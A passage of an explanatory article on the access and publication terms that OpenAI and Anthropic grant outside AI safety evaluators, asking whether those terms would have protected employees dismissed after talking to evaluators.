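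The rules on talking to staff matter most to anyone in Korbak's position. Von Arx complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI keeps a list of approved employees, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

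Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a fair argument for this rule, because employees can be mistaken or speak carelessly. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency", meaning openness about the conditions of the work when the evidence has to stay private. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

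The pilots are far more limited than researchers had proposed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI governance research group GovAI, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce has six weeks. It expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, although the two sides have not settled the details.

### Would these terms have prevented the dispute?

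Among these cases, OpenAI's new rules come closest to resolving Korbak's. As METR's technical contact, he would surely have been on any list of approved employees, so the rules would have confirmed that he could talk to METR. But he says the complaint was about *how* he talked to METR, which a list of names doesn't settle.

Anthropic's terms are more helpful because they give employees a comparison to use. Under them, Korbak could have asked himself whether he would tell a colleague on the alignment team the same thing. If so, he could tell METR, and a manager who objected would have to explain why. The standard is imprecise, but an engineer can apply it during a conversation without calling a lawyer. Anthropic can be generous at this stage because it can still remove secrets before publication.

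OpenAI's rule on confirming what employees say could also have eased the company's anxiety, since an indiscreet remark to an evaluator would not automatically become public. But the rule could expose the employee who made the remark. When evaluators ask OpenAI to confirm something an employee told them, the company learns that somebody said it. If only a few approved people knew the fact, OpenAI could probably guess who.

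Neither company's terms would have helped Wang much. Her dispute concerns an executive's mailbox, and OpenAI's access logs and IT records would be far better evidence than any agreement with an evaluator. The terms also don't cover the alleged leak to The Information, since an evaluator's right to ask questions does not give employees a right to brief reporters. Balesni's case is less clear. If he shared material with people outside these programmes, he would have needed a separate procedure in which a named colleague checked and approved the edited version before he sent it.

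A larger gap is that evaluators' rights to see documents and publish findings do not protect an employee who is accused after helping them. OpenAI could offer that protection without revealing its secrets, because its agreement with Transluce already involves a suitable body, the Safety and Security Committee, which is an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disagreements to the committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted report.

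Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the same committee, but only after they had lost their jobs. OpenAI could let the committee review any dismissal that involves contact with an evaluator before it takes effect, and require written reasons. The company could suspend the employee's access during the review if it feared another leak. Anthropic needs a similar rule, because employees it has encouraged to speak freely to METR should know who will judge them if a manager later decides they said too much.
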